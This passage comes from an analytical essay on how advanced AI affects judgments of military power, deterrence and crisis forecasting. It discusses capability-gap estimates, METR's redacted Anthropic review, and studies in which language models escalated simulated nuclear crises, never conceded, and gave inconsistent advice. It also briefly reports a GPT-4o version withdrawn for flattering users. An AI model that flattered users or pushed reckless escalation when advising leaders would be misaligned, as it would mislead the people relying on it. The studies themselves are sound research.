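Advanced AI could also make limited wars more attractive to the country that leads in it. Goldstein and Salib think a country with AGI might be able to win proxy wars, in which rivals back opposing sides without fighting each other, even if it could never safely invade another nuclear power. On this view, if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory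 that its nuclear-armed rival does not consider vital. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could disable American forces in the region at the start.

He guesses, however, that once both sides have the technology, it will favour the defence on land, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. Nuclear weapons do not correct a government's mistaken belief that the technology favours the attacker. If that government also believes that its rival will not risk a nuclear war over the disputed territory, it may attack because of an untested theory about what AI can do for its army.

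## The view that advanced AI makes military power harder to judge

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect untested beliefs about AI to become more common and more dangerous. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but AI has no comparable units. Rendall and colleagues describe current ways of assessing it as imprecise, unscientific and often wrong. They expect countries to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. Two sides might then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

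Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American national security experts, none of whom was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security. Lasers and hypersonic missiles are hard to predict too, but experts disagree far more widely about AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's AI centre, told the researchers that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

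### Why AI resists counting

During the Cold War, American and Soviet analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs and watch each other's test flights. An AI model is harder to assess because its results depend on how much computing power its owner uses to run it. Pruet and colleagues point out that a model can often do a task it would otherwise fail when given enough computing power to reason for longer.

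Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has an independent 2% chance of getting into a certain network on each attempt, and its operators can tell when it has succeeded. An analyst who tries the model ten times has an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time. A government that runs it 200 times has a 98% chance of getting in at least once. The analyst and the government would describe the same model's abilities very differently.

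A model is also easy to copy. A country that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a country that steals the plans for a missile still has to build a factory and produce the missiles, which may take years. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. If the leader doesn't notice the theft, it will go on believing in an advantage it has lost. Capabilities also spread without theft, through models that anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that such models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less.

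Research may also become harder to see. Major military advances used to require many scientists and a lot of money, which gave rivals some warning. Pruet and colleagues think AI might make important discoveries inside a small data centre, where outsiders could see almost nothing. Governments have kept discoveries secret before. The British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key, and hid it for years before other researchers described it publicly. If AI does more of the research, governments may face more such surprises.

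An analyst who knew exactly which models a rival had would still need to know how well its armed forces had assimilated them, the factor Danzig stressed. Pruet and colleagues compare AI with electricity, which factories at first used only to replace their central source of mechanical power. An army might likewise buy excellent models and gain little from them until it changed how its headquarters worked. A rival could learn about the purchase from a contract, but would find it much harder to learn whether the headquarters worked differently.

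Cyberattacks are especially hard to include in an estimate of military power, because a state that reveals its access to a rival's network will usually lose that access. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when it came to light in 2023. Rendall and colleagues also fear that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

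Suppose A's hackers have secretly entered B's air-defence network. A believes that disabling the network would raise its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7. B doesn't know about the intrusion and puts A's chance at 0.5. If each side would lose 0.05 of the disputed prize's value by fighting, A will accept no less than 0.65 of the prize and B will concede no more than 0.55, so mutual optimism rules out a deal. A could correct B's estimate by revealing the intrusion, but B would then secure the network and A's chance would fall back to 0.5. If B has since replaced the software, A may also start a war relying on access it no longer has.

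AI may make such access cheaper to obtain but shorter-lived. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Such an attack works only until the update arrives, so even an attacker's list of its own usable weapons can quickly go out of date.

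Battle would be the best test, but no two great powers have fought each other with advanced AI systems. AI Prospects lists earlier technologies that performed unexpectedly in war, including tanks, machine guns and chemical weapons in the First World War, radar and strategic bombing in the Second, and small drones more recently. Systems that work well in controlled conditions may also fail badly against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. Rendall and colleagues note that extensive evidence already shows that adversaries can manipulate frontier models.

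### Doubt and false confidence

AI Prospects starts from much the same uncertainties but argues that they favour cooperation. If no country can justifiably feel sure of winning an AI arms race, each has a reason to look for a safer arrangement. On this view, the danger would come if one side became convinced, rightly or wrongly, that it was losing. Rendall and colleagues also argue that ignorance could prevent a war, because superintelligence does not yet exist and leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are unlikely to attack a rival for trying to build it.

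The two arguments are compatible, because a government can lack good evidence without being aware of it. Suppose neither side can tell how AI has changed the balance of power, and each therefore puts its own chance of winning at 0.5. Their estimates add up to 1, so a deal is possible. The danger arises if each side instead guesses optimistically about what it doesn't know. Many Western experts did something similar in 2022 when they predicted a quick Russian victory in Ukraine.

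Rendall and colleagues think miscalculation is most likely in a crisis, when leaders have little time and must deal with huge amounts of AI-generated data. Deception, possibly by a third party, could make this worse. Pruet and colleagues worry that the present calm may be misleading. Governments may be putting off costly decisions because they do not know what AI will do. This would create what they call "a period of false stability", which a convincing demonstration could end suddenly.

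### Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI

Public estimates of the gap mostly compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As of December 2026, the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Researchers usually express the gap in months, by asking how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight model does now.

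In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, based on an index of overall capability. In October 2026, it put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which has more direct military uses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025.

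The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* states that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

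| Source | Basis of the comparison | Estimated lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | State-of-the-art models overall | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall index of capabilities | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
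| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Interconnects | An analyst's overall judgment | 6 to 18 months |

These figures do not necessarily contradict one another, since they cover different dates and skills. But an American official could cite a real measurement of ten months to argue that China was far behind, and a Chinese official could cite an equally real one of three months to argue that it had nearly caught up.

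The comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that the American developer Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and was using internally. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. The gap between open and closed models only approximates the gap between the two countries, since developers in either country can release open-weight models or keep their models closed.

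AISI is a British government body, but Britain is not one of the two main rivals. Deterrence depends on the estimates that leaders in Washington and Beijing rely on, which intelligence agencies normally keep secret. Each government may therefore be uncertain about both its rival's AI and what its rival believes.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast AI is improving. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

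If both sides improve at this rate and one is m months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(m ÷ 3.6).

If the leader's best model can do 27-hour tasks, a model three months behind can do tasks of about 15 hours, and a model seven months behind can do tasks of about 7 hours. The leader's tasks are longer by a factor of about 1.8 with the three-month lag and 3.8 with the seven-month lag. If the public lag is three months but only the leader has an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one, the true lag is six months and the factor is about 3.2. If only the rival has such a model, the two are level.

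The calculation assumes that a lag on other benchmarks would carry over to METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found the doubling time fairly reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours might be 12 or 62. An error that affected both countries' models equally would not change the ratio of their horizons, so it may be easier to tell how far ahead a country is than what its models can do.

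Neither factor is a measure of military power. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that testers can check, whereas a commander often has to act without knowing the right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than on benchmarks.

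There is also no general rule for turning a factor of 1.8 or 3.8 in time horizon into a chance of winning a war. An army still needs missiles, secure communications and officers who trust the software. A model that can do 7-hour tasks may be worth more, if every brigade's planning staff uses it, than a 27-hour model that the armed forces have not yet approved for secret work. In other fields, such as finding weaknesses in a rival's command network, a much smaller difference between models might decide whether an attack succeeds.

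### What outsiders could not see at Anthropic

In 2026, METR had unusually good access to a leading AI developer but could not share most of what it found most informative. Anthropic had invited it to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed staff and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

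Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on much of the redacted evidence.

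In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might have shown other developers how to go faster. He also said that outsiders and policymakers find it hard to judge the speed of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

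Anthropic's public risk report in August had suggested a smaller speedup, saying that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which also had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

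The figure of 1.97 is just under 2, so it doesn't contradict "not yet by a factor of 2". But a small change in wording can matter when a company or government has set a limit at a particular number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

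A foreign intelligence service might obtain some of the redacted evidence by spying, but might not know how to interpret it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Infobae reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A spy who stole only the poll results could badly overestimate how much the model speeds up the company.

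Uncertainty about the pace of research can soon matter more than uncertainty about the present gap. In one year, a developer working at 1.3 times its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in 1.3 years, while at 3 times its old pace it makes 3 years' worth. The difference is 1.7 years, whereas Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of how far open-weight models lag, for overall capability and for cybersecurity, differ by only two or three months. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since a rival might speed up as well. METR's study also covered only one company and did not examine military power, but it shows how hard it is to measure an important part of the competition, even with the developer's help.

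### A wargame about a rival's unknown AI

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, tested whether people act differently when they don't know how a rival uses AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, which had a treaty to defend Orange State against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The organisers used invented countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

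CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups and put them in separate rooms. Both groups received the same information about the crisis, the military balance and their government's aims. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, and that the two sides were roughly balanced. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. The players did not know that the organisers had decided all of Purple's moves in advance, and that Purple would escalate whatever Green did.

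In the first round, Purple and Orange were in a standoff over a maritime dispute. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response or in their average severity. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds. But the group that knew Purple's AI chose the mildest responses ten times, compared with four times for the other group. Moderately strong responses, which players used to test Purple's reactions, made up 36% of choices in the group that knew Purple's AI and 60% in the other.

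The discussions suggest why. Players who didn't know about Purple's AI wanted more diplomatic contact and more surveillance to find out how Purple was using it. They worried that the extra surveillance might look like preparation for an attack, but decided the information was worth the risk.

Purple then fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players had to choose a military response and a part of Purple's military network to target. Those who knew about Purple's AI talked about confusing the systems that supported Purple's leaders, which might slow the crisis down. Those who did not know preferred to attack Purple's weapons, because they were unsure how Purple made decisions. The difference was again not statistically significant.

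In the last round, Purple attacked Green's satellites, warning radars and airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons. CSIS found its only statistically significant difference between the groups in this round. The group that knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave room for a settlement, while the other group chose a stronger conventional attack, hoping to shock Purple into stopping. Both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

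The result fits the concern that ignorance about a rival's AI could make a war worse, but it is weak evidence. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of the rival's AI made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one of six would appear significant at the usual 5% level. Players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so their choices were probably not fully independent. CSIS says the study needs more players, more non-Americans and more than two levels of that knowledge.

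The game also could not show whether ignorance starts wars, because Purple attacked in every case. It tested how people respond to an attack when they lack information. The players who lacked information were not noticeably overconfident, and they seem to have hit back harder because they were unsure. Rendall and colleagues describe a different danger, in which both sides expect to win.

### What remains visible

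One objection is that the physical basis of AI is hard to hide. Advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, which require buildings, electricity and cooling. Companies announce their investments, and satellites can photograph construction sites. Pruet and colleagues could make a rough public estimate that the United States had more than five million AI chips in early 2026. They also note that the first developers to reach important thresholds have been those investing enormous computing resources, and that AI has tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If these patterns continue, a state may be able to infer a good deal about a rival's other AI abilities from the rival's chips and its scores on a few tests.

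Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that would make such estimates more useful. "National Inference Compute" is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time it needs to redirect its computing power to national use in an emergency. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival could still be weaker at the start of a war if those chips belonged to many companies and took months to redirect.

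Computing power is only a rough guide to AI capability, because some software gets much more out of the same chips. Suppose A has ten times as many chips as B, and either side's software could be up to five times as efficient as the other's. A's useful output could then be anywhere from 2 to 50 times B's, so the chip count shows that A is ahead but not by how much. AI Prospects notes that new algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power that AI needs, which undermines predictions based on hardware.

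METR's study of Anthropic shows how this can mislead an observer. METR was confident that the company's faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce new models, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Someone who tracked only the growth of training compute would have missed a near doubling in the pace of improvement. Tracking all the company's computing power might have worked better, since AI that helps with research also uses computing power.

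The objection is stronger for weapons than for software. A country still has to build the weapons that AI designs, as Fearon notes of missile defence, and its rival can watch the factories and tests. Surprise is more likely where AI adds to military power without much new equipment, as in cyberattacks, planning and intelligence analysis. Counting chips and weapons can probably prevent a government from mistaking a weak country for a great power. But two governments with accurate counts could still differ by 0.2 or more in their estimates of one side's chance of winning a war. If each expected to lose only 0.05 by fighting, a difference of 0.1 could be enough to rule out a deal.

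## The view that advanced AI could help states judge each other better

AI may give governments better tools for judging military power, though it may also make that power harder to judge. Sarah Kreps makes the fullest case that AI could help in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She fears a long period before AGI in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are to building it, assume the worst, and may even start a preventive war. Her precedent is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises, including over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

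### Why a faster race might be safer

Reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments foresee where a crisis is heading. She describes it as "cognitive infrastructure" that could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the domestic political effects of a blockade, or the chance that a proxy conflict will spread. In her view, crises escalate mostly because rivals misread each other's signals and limits, and rarely because either side wants a war.

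Under the arrangement Kreps describes, governments and companies would build their own simulation platforms and agree on common ways to test them, choose their assumptions and present their results. They would take part voluntarily and keep their secrets. Kreps considers a single worldwide system under the United Nations implausible. Kreps would welcome AI's tendency to make things more uniform, which critics complain about in media and creative work, if it led rivals to expect the same consequences from the same military move.

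The bargaining model supports part of this argument. A deal is possible whenever the two sides' estimates are close enough, even if both are wrong. Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, but both governments trust a forecast of 0.5. If each would lose 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute by fighting, both would prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. A shared mistake about escalation is more dangerous. If both governments trust a forecast that a blockade will not lead to fighting, one may impose it and the other may challenge it, each expecting the other to back down. Kreps acknowledges that shared systems could compound flawed assumptions if governments treated the results as neutral truth.

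Kreps's argument also assumes that the main governments and rival companies can follow one another's progress through information such as published evaluations, the scale of training runs and the amount of computing power in use. Outsiders could check some of this information by tracking chips, auditing hardware and measuring electricity use. Developers could still keep their code and training data secret. Kreps admits that a country that opens up may lose ground to one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. She hopes that countries will open up in small steps that others can verify.

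Without that openness, faster AI progress could make matters worse, because intelligence about a rival's AI would go out of date sooner. At the doubling rate METR measured in 2026, a six-month-old report would understate the time horizon of a rival's models by a factor of about 3.2. If doubling took twice as long, the factor would be about 1.8. A faster race would shorten the uncertain period, but each side would know less about the other's AI during it. The openness Kreps assumes is also hard to get. Even Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence from the public, and a Chinese or American developer would presumably show a foreign government much less than Anthropic showed METR.

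### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage objects to a fast race because competitors cut corners on safety, and he sees signs of this in the AI industry. He points out that in 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change. But companies were still releasing models with problems they could easily have found, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

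Brundage expects this pressure to cause international crises as well as faulty products. In a "flash war", which he compares to the stock market's flash crash of 2010, automated systems on both sides would react to each other faster than leaders could follow. A hotline would not help much if the fighting escalated before leaders could call each other. A government might also attack because it believed a rival was close to building AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Better forecasts would not prevent such an attack if the government's fear were correct. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and build contacts between their armed forces, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

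Kreps and Brundage also expect different timetables. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, though she thought systems with some of its properties might come sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would be better and cheaper than people at almost every economically valuable task done on a computer. Fast progress since 2025 has made a 15-year wait look less likely. If Brundage is nearly right, the uncertain period, which Kreps worries will be long, will be short anyway, and going even faster would gain little.

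The collection's editors think the disagreement depends on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. There is good reason to think it does, because a developer with a small lead can lose it by explaining how it got ahead. If so, the competitors in Kreps's fast and open race would need a reason to be open that the race itself does not provide.

### AI and human forecasters

Recent forecasting contests partially test Kreps's claim that AI could help governments foresee events. In early 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions about politics, business, technology and other subjects. The professionals won by 1.25 points, a margin too small to be statistically significant, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, nine of the ten professionals outscored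 every individual AI system.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts this and planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026.

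On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and that the contest only covers events up to four months ahead. These comparisons have different weaknesses, but their results agree. AI is now about as good as the best people at answering questions about the next few months that forecasters can research from public sources.

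AI forecasting is also much cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The winner of the cup built his system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, so even a poor country could afford something similar. Governments are already paying for AI forecasting. The British startup Mantic, for example, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

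A leader in a crisis needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the government takes a particular step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best human forecasters.

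Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments have faced 1,000 dangerous crises and 1,000 mild ones, and that sending troops halves the risk of war in both kinds.

| | Troops sent | No troops sent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous crises | 800, of which 160 led to war (20%) | 200, of which 80 led to war (40%) |
| Mild crises | 200, of which 2 led to war (1%) | 800, of which 16 led to war (2%) |
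| All crises | 1,000, of which 162 led to war (16%) | 1,000, of which 96 led to war (10%) |

War is more common after governments send troops, because they usually send them when the danger of war is already high. An AI system that learned only this pattern would advise against sending troops, even though sending them makes war less likely. To avoid this mistake, the system would have to compare crises that were similar to begin with, which requires detailed information about many crises. There have been few crises between nuclear powers, and much of the information about them is secret.

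AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, as have the best human forecasters. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, but it did solve one. This bears directly on Kreps's argument, because a system may be good at forecasting oil prices and elections and still misjudge how quickly a rival's AI will improve. Researchers have also barely tested AI on forecasts over several years, the timescale on which a government decides whether it is in decline.

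### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well language models judge an opponent. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader more willing to take risks. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

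In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, such as 80 for major conventional operations, 175 for nuclear posturing and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

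At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the threat of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with at least a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Average error in predicting the opponent |
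|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 149 points |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program made an already extreme choice worse.

Payne considers the predictions generally accurate, but their average error of 85 points is almost as large as the 95-point gap between major conventional operations and nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 tended to predict that its opponents would be more restrained than they were. It also misjudged Claude, which at higher levels of escalation usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, although Claude did it regularly enough to be predictable.

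The models made some of their worst predictions in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, because it escalated sharply as time ran out. In one game, Claude was well ahead with two turns left. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats without carrying them out and that desperation might change this, but it predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

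Payne counts another game as a failure by Gemini, which seems harsh. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning. The program then turned that warning into a war, which Gemini could not have predicted however well it understood its opponent.

In these games, an opponent's past behaviour was a good guide until its incentives changed. A real crisis is likely to involve such a change, so a good average score is weak evidence of how the models would perform when a leader most needed them. However, Payne cannot be sure that the deadlines caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

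Accurate beliefs about an opponent did not always bring restraint either. Their effect depended on whether the opponent intended to fight or hold back. When Claude played itself, each side generally believed the other's threats, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

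### The same question, asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested AI models with single questions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each scenario, the model had to recommend what a real country should do, and the researchers varied the country and some of the wording. They gave every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and collected 380,560 responses.

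In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. Less than 2% of any model's responses recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude's did.

Payne, by contrast, saw nuclear use in almost every game. Part of the difference is that each game contains many decisions, about 31 on average in Payne's, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. That is still only half of what Payne found, so the competition itself must have mattered too. His models were competing against an opponent that was also escalating, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might not come again.

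The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, which is the most troubling result for their use in advising leaders. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. This figure was 13% for Gemini and 42% for DeepSeek. A leader who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. More consistent models were not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

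Earlier experiments suggested that language models tend to escalate. In a 2024 study that Jensen and colleagues summarise, most models escalated wargames between invented countries, often suddenly. In another study, on a conflict between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than human experts. Those models are now long out of date, and the ones in the 2026 studies are also behind today's best.

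Simulations like these can show that a model is unreliable, but not that it is safe or that it would start a war. The benchmark left out the advisers, allies and option of asking for more information that leaders would normally have. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers in a small sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time, usually to combine options or add conditions. Neither study gave the same task to people, so we don't know whether human leaders would have escalated less or predicted better. A defence ministry would also give its system its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the system's advice.

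### Relying on the adviser

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks what it means for a human to be "in the loop". He lists monitoring the situation, drawing up plans and making the decision itself among the functions of nuclear command. AI could therefore influence what a president knows and which options the president is given, without making the decision. In a separate article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Lin sees benefits in uses such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but warns that some risks come from the nature of machine learning.

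People tend to trust and follow a computer's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, fear that language models will make this worse because they sound human. A leader may assume that a model has weighed the evidence and looked for the truth, when it has produced a likely sequence of words. The leader may also be tempted to shift blame onto the machine. Recent forecasting results show that such systems can still be very accurate on some questions. That accuracy may increase the danger, because a leader who has seen a system make a hundred good forecasts about elections and oil prices has little reason to expect it to fail in a nuclear crisis.

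Even a reliable system can mislead someone who doesn't consider how rare attacks are. Suppose a system looks for signs that a rival is about to strike, and the rival is preparing to do so on one day in 1,000. The system detects 99% of real preparations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. Over 100,000 days there will be 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm will be right only about 9% of the time. A leader who has heard that the system is 99% accurate may think an attack is almost certain and strike first.

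McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, discusses four biases in leaders: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a plan will take and what it will cost), the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement because the story behind it hangs together) and the prominence effect (letting the goal that seems most important outweigh everything else). She is most concerned about new nuclear powers whose rulers face few checks from institutions or public opinion. An AI adviser could correct such a ruler if he wanted to listen. But the same model may recommend restraint on one attempt and a nuclear threat on the next, so he could also keep asking until he got the answer he preferred.

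A European Leadership Network workshop (2026) looked at how the two kinds of bias interact. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers took part in a simulated nuclear crisis with unclear information and AI-generated advice, and discussed how group pressure and the AI's advice affected their judgement.

Harford raises a less obvious drawback of AI forecasting, which is that much of the value of forecasting comes from doing it. The work makes experts and decision-makers think through events they had not expected. He cites research by Philip Tetlock and others which found that taking part in forecasting contests reduces political polarisation. A government that relied on AI forecasts would miss this experience, and it might be no better at imagining how a rival sees the world.

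### Advisers built on different doctrines

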